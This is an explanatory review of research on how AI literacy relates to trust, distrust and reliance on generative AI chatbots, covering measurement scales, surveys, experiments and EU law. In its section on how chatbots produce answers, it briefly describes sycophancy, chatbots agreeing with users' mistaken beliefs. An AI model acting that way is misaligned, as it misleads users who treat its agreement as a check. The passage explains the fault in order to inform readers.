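# How AI literacy affects trust and distrust in generative AI

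## What AI literacy, trust and reliance mean, and how they are measured

AI literacy is knowing how artificial intelligence systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them. It became a public concern once generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound on request, reached a mass audience through chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot will answer almost any question in confident prose, but most users can check only a few of the answers, and they cannot see what the company behind it does with their messages. They have to decide whether to trust it with only partial evidence. Many teachers, employers and lawmakers hope that people who understand the technology will make that judgement better. Researchers have tested this, and their results depend a good deal on how they define and measure literacy and trust.

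### AI literacy and three ways of measuring it

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), a review of 150 documents, is the usual starting point. It defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The competencies do not include programming. They are grouped under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. Some are basic, such as recognising which products contain AI. The fifth competency bears most directly on trust. It involves knowing which problems AI handles well and which it handles badly, and using that knowledge to decide when to use AI.

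Long and Magerko argue that people already trust AI more for some tasks than for others, so accurate knowledge of its abilities should help them decide when to trust it. They also point out that users form mental models of how a system works, which affect what users do whether or not they are accurate. Both ideas are plausible, but a review cannot show that lessons have the intended effect. Knowledge of AI's strengths and weaknesses also becomes outdated. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans were better at most tasks involving creativity or the transfer of knowledge between fields, but a student who relied on that claim today would underestimate current chatbots.

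The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *MAILS*, developed a questionnaire that does this, the Meta AI Literacy Scale, and tested it on 300 German-speaking adults. Each item describes an ability, such as "I can develop new AI applications", and respondents rate themselves from 0 to 10. Carolus and colleagues chose self-rating because, in the psychological theory they follow, a person's belief that they can do something helps predict whether they will try it. The scale may therefore be a reasonable guide to which employees will take up AI, but it does not test whether they would notice the AI's mistakes.

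A knowledge test asks questions that have right answers. For the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gathered 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, gave those to 514 people in Germany and kept the 51 multiple-choice items that worked best. Scores correlated at .58 with another set of knowledge questions (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and at .04 with self-ratings on the short form of MAILS. Markus and colleagues had expected a low correlation with self-ratings, and treated any figure up to .20 as a sign that their test measured something other than how people see themselves.

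Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three such comparisons and found a correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. This evidence is thin because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found slightly stronger links among 288 teachers, between .07 and .24 depending on which parts of the two measures they compared. Neither result justifies using self-ratings as a measure of knowledge. This matters especially for older work. Verí notes that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a mid-2024 review relied on self-report, so findings from that period about "AI-literate" people often describe people who feel confident about AI.

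The third approach is to watch what people do with a chatbot, for instance whether they check an answer or reject a bad one. Self-ratings predict this behaviour poorly too. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), they predicted neither how students managed their use of a language model nor how well the students did on the task. Knowledge tests have a mixed record. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a general knowledge test with multiple-choice questions about realistic work situations. Scores on the situational questions tracked performance on two practical competition tasks, but the knowledge test better predicted performance when competitors had to explain their choices in their own words. Observed behaviour comes closest to what a teacher or employer cares about, but it takes a lot of work to collect, and someone who uses a chatbot well on one task may not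 do so on the next.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. The model splits the conversation so far into words and pieces of words, then computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. Developers set the numbers by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers after each error to improve its predictions. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, turns the model into an assistant that responds to requests. Many chatbots now also search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply, but they still generate text one piece at a time.

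Nothing in this loop by itself checks whether a sentence is true. On well-documented subjects, the most likely continuation is usually true because true statements dominate the training text. On obscure subjects, the model can still compute a likely continuation, but it may be an invention, such as a fake court case that looks just like a real one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that hallucinations are written in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so readers can't detect them by style. Citations help only in part. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated the sources behind a medical system's answers and judged that 61% of them supported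 the answer. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, is a separate fault. Training on ratings can encourage it, since people tend to rate agreement highly. A chatbot asked to confirm a mistaken belief may therefore repeat the mistake, so its agreement doesn't amount to a second opinion.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

In a 2004 paper on automation, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, place this among the most cited definitions of trust in AI. They separate trust in a system's performance (whether it is accurate and dependable) from moral trust (whether it is honest and avoids doing harm). Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all, because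 real trust requires a partner with motives, and a machine can only be relied on. Everett and colleagues accept that this may be right, but reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust, and that this attitude has consequences either way.

Distrust is the expectation that a system will fail or do harm. It is more than the absence of trust, because someone who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it. A person can also do both, and might trust a chatbot to fix grammar but distrust it with medical records.

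Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting an AI's answer or acting on it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Ibrahim and colleagues list other influences, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. A tired student may copy an answer he doubts, and a nervous student may refuse to use a tool she considers excellent. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can widen the gap between trust and reliance. A lesson might therefore lower people's scores on a trust questionnaire without changing their behaviour, or change their behaviour without changing their scores.

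Lee and See also supplied calibration as a standard for judging trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) explains calibrated trust as confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do, so it rises for tasks the system does well and falls for tasks it does badly.

### Counting good and bad reliance

A chatbot's answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

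| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Simple counts of these outcomes can mislead, because a user who already knew the right answer and "accepts" it from the chatbot has not relied on anything. Chanda and colleagues use a method from Schemmer and colleagues that gets around the problem. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then give a final one. The analysis keeps only the cases in which the advice could have made a difference, and yields two ratios:

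- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

Appropriate reliance can be measured by how often people accept an AI's correct answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. Both rates should be high. A person who copies everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who ignores everything gets the opposite result.

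An invented example shows why a study needs both. Mara answers a quiz, sees a chatbot's answers, and then gives her final answers. On 20 questions, only one of them is initially right, the chatbot on 12 and Mara on 8. The table shows her results before any lesson and after each of two alternative lessons.

| | No lesson | Lesson that breeds suspicion | Lesson that builds discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
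| Switched when the chatbot was right (of 12) | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Held firm when the chatbot was wrong (of 8) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Correct final answers (of 20) | 11 | 9 | 15 |

Either lesson cuts the number of wrong answers Mara accepts from six to two, so both would look successful in an experiment that showed her only wrong answers. But the suspicious Mara also turns down nine correct answers and scores lower than if she had skipped the lesson. She has only learned to switch less often, from 75% of the time before the lesson to 25% afterwards, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Discernment is the switching rate when the chatbot is right minus the rate when it is wrong, which equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance minus 100%. It is zero in the first two columns and 50 percentage points in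 the third.

The ratios don't show how often each kind of case arises. If the chatbot had been right on 18 of the 20 questions, Mara would have got 18 right by copying it blindly, but only 15 with the discerning rates in the last column. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would also have got more answers right by copying. They switched in 110 of the 171 cases where the system could have corrected them (about 64%) and held firm in 31 of the 48 where it could have misled them (about 65%). That gave them 141 correct answers, whereas always adopting the system's answer would have given them 171. This doesn't make blind copying wise, since one harmful error can outweigh several missed corrections and the user rarely knows the system's accuracy in advance. But teaching general suspicion does more harm as the systems improve.

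### When distrust is unwarranted

Distrust of a chatbot's answers is unwarranted when a person expects it to fail at a task it does reliably. Whether distrust is warranted therefore depends on the task and the version of the system. If a chatbot once invented a reference to an obscure article, a person has good reason to doubt its next obscure reference, but probably not its summary of a short letter. Researchers need to measure how accurate the answers were before they can tell whether a fall in trust after a lesson is good or bad.

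Whether trust in a provider's data handling is warranted depends on where the provider stores users' messages, who may read them, and whether it trains models on them. A user who avoids a chatbot because she believes it publishes every conversation distrusts it without warrant if the provider does not do so. A user who withholds a client's file because her account permits training on her messages has a good reason. Accuracy and data handling need to be judged separately, since a company can run an excellent model and keep far more data than its users realise. Users can test some answers against a reference book, but they would learn almost nothing about a chatbot's storage rules from using it for a year.

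### Why a correlation does not predict the effect of a lesson

Much of the evidence on literacy and trust comes from surveys that measure both at the same time. In Carolus and colleagues' sample, self-rated literacy correlated at .47 with a positive attitude toward AI. This doesn't establish that teaching people about AI would make them like it more. Carolus and colleagues suggest that people who already like AI may spend more time with it and so become more competent, or at least feel so. A third factor, such as a technical job, could also produce both. The correlation can even become negative with a different measure. Verí describes a knowledge test given to 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how to judge knowledge claims, trusted generative AI less.

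To learn what a lesson does, researchers need to assign it at random, so that the taught and untaught groups differ only by chance beforehand. Many then also claim mediation, meaning that the lesson changed behaviour by changing something else, usually literacy. They calculate this indirect effect by multiplying two estimates. If a lesson raises scores on a knowledge test by 2 points and, among people with the same teaching, each extra point is associated with a 3-percentage-point rise in how often they check answers, the indirect effect through knowledge is 2 × 3 = 6 percentage points. If the taught group checks answers 10 percentage points more often overall, the other 4 came from something else, perhaps a reminder to be careful.

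Random assignment prevents confounding only in the first of those estimates. The test scores were not randomly assigned, and conscientious students may both learn more and check more, which would make knowledge appear to affect checking more than it does. A trial can therefore give good evidence that a lesson worked but much weaker evidence about why it worked.

### The legal duty to support AI literacy

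Article 4 of the EU's AI Act nonetheless made AI literacy a legal duty from 2 February 2025, as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) records. It originally required providers and deployers of AI systems, including businesses that only use them, to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff as best they could. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the article but kept its rationale, that people need skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Legislators softened the duty because they judged the old one a burden, especially on smaller firms. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The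 Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and national authorities could begin enforcing the article days later, as Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, reports from the European Commission's guidance. Under that guidance, employers need no certificate or set course, so they can meet the duty without checking whether their staff have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

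## Why people who know less about AI are often keener to use it

Many people assume that the public would be keener on AI if they understood it better. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more than others do, less, or about the same. Most people in each group answered "more" (67% of 63 X users, 73% of 30 LinkedIn users, 74% of 38 business students and 64% of 301 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants). The researchers also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who know more about AI.

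The three researchers, who work in marketing, had also expected people who know more about AI to be more willing to use it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni explains that they found the opposite by accident. They had written a test of AI knowledge for another project and wanted to check that it predicted something obvious, such as willingness to use AI. High scorers were less willing. The team suspected a mistake and reran the study several times, but got the same result. They also asked some language models to predict the result, and the models' predictions were wrong too.

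### The seven studies

Tully and colleagues call a person's inclination to use AI "receptivity". They compared it with literacy in seven studies, none of which relied on self-ratings. Three used a 25-question multiple-choice test, which the team shortened from 47 questions with input from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Another three used a 17-question test generated by Claude and ChatGPT-4, with one question for each of Long and Magerko's competencies. The remaining study compared countries.

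| Study | Sample | Literacy measure | Outcome | Change in outcome per extra right answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI skills and jobs | Share of people agreeing with four positive statements about AI | −6.1 percentage points per doubling of the index | −.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −.05 | −.23 |
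| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −.09 | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −.10 | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1–7) | −.04 | −.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −.05 | −.19 |
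| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −.12 for tasks that seem to need human qualities, +.08 for other tasks | n/a |

The correlations, calculated from the test statistics in the paper, range from moderate to almost zero. In Study 4, people one standard deviation above the average test score got about nine more questions right than people one standard deviation below it, and the two groups' preferences differed by about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. In Study 5, the same comparison gives a preference difference of about 0.2 points.

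The country study has the largest correlation, but it is weak evidence about individuals. Its literacy measure is a Tortoise Media index that combines AI job titles, programming activity and course-taking, so it reflects a country's AI workforce more than what ordinary residents understand. The data on attitudes come from an Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Richer countries also tend to have more AI specialists and less enthusiasm for AI. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, the link shrank by about 40% but remained statistically significant.

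Study 2 comes closest to measuring reliance. Students saw a report written by ChatGPT and then imagined using the chatbot for an opinion piece, a history report, a poem and a story. Their options ranged from not using it, through using it for ideas or a first draft, to submitting its text unchanged. Students with lower AI literacy scores were more likely to say they would use the chatbot at all, and they also chose to use more of its work. But the choices were hypothetical, and no student had to decide whether a particular answer from the chatbot was right.

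In Study 3, Tully and colleagues asked about past use instead. This was a hard test of their claim, because people who use AI a lot might learn about it from using it. People who scored lower on AI literacy still reported using AI more. The link held after the researchers adjusted for gender, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology. People who knew more about AI were more ready to adopt new technology in general.

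The two tests cover a mix of topics. The longer one includes questions about payment-card security, American health-privacy law and where "the cloud" stores data. Neither has a question about whether a chatbot can invent a reference. The shorter test treats "pattern recognition" as the right answer for where AI typically excels and "creativity" as a wrong one, which looks dated now. Scores on the shorter test correlated at .51 with general knowledge. A high score therefore shows broad technical awareness, but a high scorer may still be unable to spot a chatbot's mistakes.

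### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues trace this keenness to the awe people feel when AI does tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as feelings, beliefs or a sense of humour. For example, an AI system might predict which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows that software can learn patterns from past examples can see how it might do this without finding anything funny, but someone who doesn't know this may suppose that it has a sense of humour. The AI then seems magical to them, and they feel awe, as people do when they meet something too vast to fit their understanding of the world. This awe makes them keener to use AI. Tully and colleagues compare this to a conjuring trick, which loses much of its charm once the audience knows how it works.

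Participants in Study 4 rated their agreement with seven statements about AI seeming magical, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those with lower AI literacy scores agreed more. The indirect effect of literacy through magic had a 95% confidence interval from −.03 to −.01, while the total link between literacy and keenness to use AI was −.10. Magic therefore accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link. Study 5 added questions about awe. The indirect effect through magic and then awe was between −.05 and −.02, which could account for the whole link, though the link was much smaller in this study (−.04).

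Like most mediation analyses, these do not establish that awe makes people want to use AI, because a person who is already excited about AI may both agree that it is awe-inspiring and want to use it.

A better test of this explanation is to vary the task. If AI appeals more to people with low AI literacy because it seems magical, they should be no keener than others to use it for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In Study 6, participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for each of 26 tasks, and a separate group of 100 people rated how much each task called for distinctively human qualities. The gap in preference for AI between people with low and high literacy was smaller on tasks that called less for these qualities.

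Study 7 tested the idea more directly with ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same field. One group of participants considered tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, caring for and counselling the dying, and creating a recipe to represent a culture. The other group considered the paired tasks, such as checking a news outlet's sources, analysing medical test results and scaling up a recipe for a crowd. People with lower AI literacy scores were again keener on AI for the first set of tasks, but people with higher scores were keener for the second.

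The reversal means that "people who know less are keener on AI" is too broad. The more knowledgeable participants also distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task. At one standard deviation above the average test score, the preference for AI was about 1.7 points higher for the second set of tasks than for the first, compared with about 0.6 points at one standard deviation below the average. This resembles calibrated trust, but Tully and colleagues did not measure how well AI performs any of these tasks, so the knowledgeable participants may have misjudged which ones suit AI. For example, a current chatbot can write a competent editorial but still make mistakes when checking sources.

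Careless answering could produce part of the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and average about 4 on a seven-point scale, which looks like enthusiasm for AI on tasks where most people want a human and reluctance on tasks where most people want AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks in most of the studies, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

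In an extra study that appears only in the paper's appendix, 1,032 American adults considered using AI to write a birthday song for a friend. Half read a description of AI music as enchanting and awe-inspiring, and the other half read that it was fast, precise and efficient. The descriptions were meant to change how magical AI seemed. The correlation between literacy and willingness to use AI was −.12 with the magical description and −.06 with the practical one. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = .38). The evidence that seeing AI as magical explains the link between literacy and willingness is therefore weaker than the evidence for the link itself.

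### Why wanting to use AI is not the same as trusting it

Tully and colleagues found no sign that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because they overestimate its abilities. In Study 5, people with lower literacy scores rated AI as less capable of seven tasks, including driving a car and composing a song. In a follow-up with 203 people and the 26 tasks from Study 6, ratings of AI's capability did not differ significantly with literacy. In another follow-up, with 202 people, those with lower scores thought it less ethical to give AI the same 26 tasks. People with lower scores in Study 5 were also more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete.

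Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which are close to beliefs about its capability and ethics. People with low AI literacy thought AI was no more capable or ethical than other people did, and sometimes less so, yet they were keener to use it. These findings are compatible because people can want to use a free and impressive tool even if they doubt its results.

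Some press coverage confused willingness to use AI with trust in it. In *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann wrote that people trust AI less as they learn more about it. Yet on the beliefs closest to trust, people who knew less about AI were either less favorable or no different. The article also treats a difference between people as a change within the same people. Tully and colleagues did not teach participants about AI, and they leave the effect of teaching to future research. GW TAI (2025), the trustworthy-AI initiative at Appel's university, used "receptivity" rather than "trust" in its summary.

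The paper contains one statement about trust, used in Studies 1 and 5: "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies". In Study 1, agreement was higher in countries with lower scores on the AI index, as it was for the other three statements. This gives the headline a little support, but the statement is about companies rather than the accuracy of an AI's answers, and the result concerns countries in 2021.

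The researchers are partly responsible for the second leap. They write that efforts to demystify AI "may inadvertently reduce its appeal", and suggest that companies could promote an "aura of magic" to customers who know little about it, but should not exploit them. Longoni told The Capitol Forum that the work describes a pattern and does not recommend preying on anyone. She also rejected two popular readings of it. The team did not measure intelligence, and it did not show that people who know little about AI overrate their own knowledge, since it never asked participants how much they thought they knew.

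### Surveys in which literacy goes with more trust

That missing question matters, because the largest survey on the subject relies heavily on it and points the other way. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. People with AI training or education were almost twice as likely to trust and accept AI as people without it. The same pattern appeared between groups of countries:

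| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Report moderate or high knowledge of AI | 64% | 46% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |
| Report AI training or education | 50% | 32% |

Most of these literacy figures are self-ratings, and people's confidence is only loosely connected to their understanding. Across all 47 countries, 60% of people said they could use AI effectively, but 48% said they knew little about it. Gillespie and colleagues also included a small knowledge check, which asked whether social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI. People in emerging economies did better on this as well (70% against 61%). But all three technologies use AI, so anyone who answered yes to every question would get full marks.

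Literacy was also a modest predictor of trust in their statistical model, which considered four influences together. Belief in adequate laws and responsible institutions had by far the largest weight (.62), followed by expected benefits (.23), literacy (.11) and worry about risks (−.08). They call these influences "drivers" of trust but state that such models do not establish causes. For example, high earners were much more likely than low earners to have AI training (70% against 18%) and twice as likely to trust AI, so some of the apparent effect of training on trust may come from higher income.

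Trust can also change while knowledge stays the same. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with a survey of 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of them by 2024, but average self-rated knowledge had not changed. They think willingness fell because people had probably seen more of AI's mistakes by then.

The survey's questions about behaviour give a more hopeful picture of literacy, though the answers are self-reported. Among employees, literacy was the strongest predictor of using AI at work and of "critical engagement", which includes checking AI's output and considering its limitations. People who feel literate therefore say they trust AI more and check it more. They may know when checking is worthwhile or may simply be confident, and a questionnaire cannot separate these explanations.

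*Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI and Science Information* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller Danish survey that tested knowledge with questions that had right answers. It covered 514 adults in August and September 2024. Only 18% agreed that they could trust generative AI. Most (76%) knew that its answers are not always true, but only 40% knew that it produces text by predicting the next word. The researchers then mapped the connections among 29 answers and background characteristics, keeping only links that the other variables could not explain.

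Knowledge went with less trust in generative AI on one question and a warmer attitude toward it on another, so a single literacy score would have combined two opposite patterns. People who considered generative AI reliable were more likely to believe, wrongly, that it draws only on trustworthy sources, which is almost the same as believing that it is reliable. People who felt that generative AI welcomes engagement from users were more likely to know that it takes the earlier conversation into account, perhaps because people notice both after chatting with it for a while.

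### Why the results point in different directions

These findings conflict, possibly because researchers are measuring different kinds of literacy or different outcomes.

| Literacy measure | Outcome | People with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (Carolus and colleagues) | Positive attitude toward AI | More positive |
| Mostly self-rating and training (Gillespie and colleagues) | Trust in AI | More trusting |
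| Knowledge test (the Israeli survey that Verí describes) | Trust in generative AI | Less trusting on some kinds of knowledge |
| Single knowledge questions (Agergaard and colleagues) | Two aspects of trust | More or less trusting, depending on the question |
| Knowledge test (Tully and colleagues) | Preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities | Less keen |
| Knowledge test (Tully and colleagues) | Preference for AI on other tasks | Keener |

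The results probably differ in large part because studies measure literacy in different ways. Both of the results that rest mainly on self-ratings are positive, while those from knowledge tests are mixed. Self-ratings hardly correlate with test scores, so people who are confident about AI often aren't knowledgeable about it. It also makes sense that people who feel comfortable with AI would like it and be willing to rely on it.

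The 47-country survey and the study by Tully and colleagues found opposite patterns, and the difference between trust and willingness to use AI explains less of that conflict than the labels suggest. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the survey counted people as trusting if they were willing, for example, to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. That is close to what Tully and colleagues call receptivity.

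Even when researchers measure literacy with a proper test, the result depends on which outcome they study. In Study 7, Tully and colleagues kept the same test but changed the tasks, and the link reversed. Reported use does not always fall as literacy rises, either. Agergaard and colleagues note that earlier analyses from their seven-country project found higher literacy, more trust and more awareness of AI's limits among people who use generative AI to look up science. Tully and colleagues found more use among people with low scores, but they asked American online workers about image generators, design services and sleep apps as well as chatbots.

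None of these teams gave the same people a self-rating, a full knowledge test, a trust questionnaire and a choice about whether to use AI, so the two explanations can't be fully separated. The surveys also don't show whether more knowledgeable people are right to be warier of some uses and keener on others, because none compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received.

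## Whether learning about AI reduces distrust

Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, which casts doubt on the common explanation that people distrust AI because they do not understand it. However, they compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not teach anyone. A better test of whether learning about AI reduces distrust is to give people information about it and then measure their trust.

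### An experiment with news about AI

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment on how learning about AI affects trust, run in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a nationally representative panel of US adults. Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned 744 people to read three short texts about advances in AI and 747 to read three about other scientific advances. After each text, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5. They also rated how well they understood the advance, whether it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them.

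| Subject | AI text | Comparison text | Trust in the AI advance, relative to the other (standard deviations) | Share of the gap linked to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 | 7% |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 | 1% |
| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 | 10% |

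People trusted the AI advance less on all three subjects. But the experiment can't show whether reading about AI raised or lowered their trust in it, because everyone read about an advance and nobody rated their trust beforehand. Someone who read about the cancer software may have trusted AI more afterward, but still less than another person trusted the mRNA treatment. To find out, Nikolova and Angrisani would have needed a third group that rated the same AI tools without reading about them.

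The texts also differ in more than whether they involve AI. The one about romantic love reports a finding, while the one about Replika describes a product. Trusting a finding means believing it, but trusting a companion chatbot might mean being willing to confide in it. This pair produced the largest gap. The two medical texts are more alike, since both describe a new way of dealing with cancer, and they produced the smallest gap.

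Participants' distrust of the medical AI software may also have been unwarranted. The texts described software that had missed fewer cases than conventional methods in clinical trials, and an mRNA treatment that had worked only in laboratory cells and mice. This information gave at least as much reason to trust the software as the treatment, yet participants trusted the software less.

Nikolova and Angrisani estimated that people's understanding of the advances explained little of the gap, which suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for it. The four other ratings, including understanding, together accounted for 46% of the gap in language, 90% in medicine and 64% in relationships. For language, fear mattered most; for medicine, weaker excitement; and for relationships, doubts about the benefit to society. These are mediation estimates, so some of the reported fear may be a result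 of distrust rather than a cause. Participants also rated their own understanding, and may have understood less than they thought.

Participants' prior awareness of AI or science made no difference to the gap. However, only about 8% chose one of the top two awareness levels, so the result provides little evidence about people who know the field well.

The gap in trust between the two advances was larger in some groups than in others. In medicine, almost the whole gap came from women (0.35 standard deviations, against 0.03 for men). In language, the gap was 1.04 among people over 60 and 0.58 among younger people. White and US-born participants also showed larger gaps in language and relationships. Nikolova and Angrisani made these comparisons after their main analysis, so other researchers need to check them on new samples. In *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a Brookings article about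 the experiment, they suggest that clearer communication about AI's benefits and limits could build trust, but they did not compare different ways of communicating.

### How reliance changes with knowledge

A short news item teaches people very little, so another approach is to compare people with a wider range of AI knowledge and see whether they take an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid it, people who knew a little would overestimate it, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved.

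In one experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the suggestion was right or wrong. They also scored participants' background in AI using their answers to two quiz questions and their own reports of how much they had heard about AI, programmed or used AI applications.

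In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the lowest background score changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% at a middling score and fell to 16% at the top. The fall is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give 16% for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where they give about 19%. Only 25 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

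The rise from 20% to 25% fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people less averse to AI, but it does not show that they had distrusted AI too much before. The advice was wrong about half the time, so changing answers more often would not by itself have made anyone more accurate.

The study also predates current chatbots. Horowitz and Kahn ran it in 2022, and their imaginary algorithm only chose between two labels for a picture. A chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject and give reasons for its answers, so people may respond to its advice differently.

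Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the original survey. The cadets had a stronger background in AI (0.41 against 0.25) and followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. But they rejected correct advice about as often as the other group did (44.4% against 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from over-reliance does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

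The rejection figures are a poor basis for that inference because they appear to include people who already agreed with the advice. Each cadet did five of the easier rounds that this analysis covers and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which would give roughly 520 trials in total. The analysis contains 516, so it almost certainly includes trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but something about the cadets' training or selection other than AI knowledge may explain it. Once Kahn and colleagues adjusted for whether someone was a cadet, background in AI no longer predicted who followed wrong advice.

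### A weekend of discussing chatbots

Deliberative forums give people much more time to learn. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, provide balanced information, let people question experts and poll them before and after. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online in small groups to discuss 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should remember past conversations.

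The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries. It rose most in Spain, by 8.8 percentage points to 74.6%. In the other three it rose by between 4 and 5 points, to 81.7% in Brazil, 61% in Germany and 54.4% in the United States.

Yet participants became more critical in some ways. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by over 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, and by 3 to 4 points in Brazil and Germany. Among Germans, agreement rose most for the statement that chatbots raise privacy concerns by requiring personal information. But fewer people in every country agreed that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, with a drop of only 0.7 points in the United States and 7.1 in Brazil.

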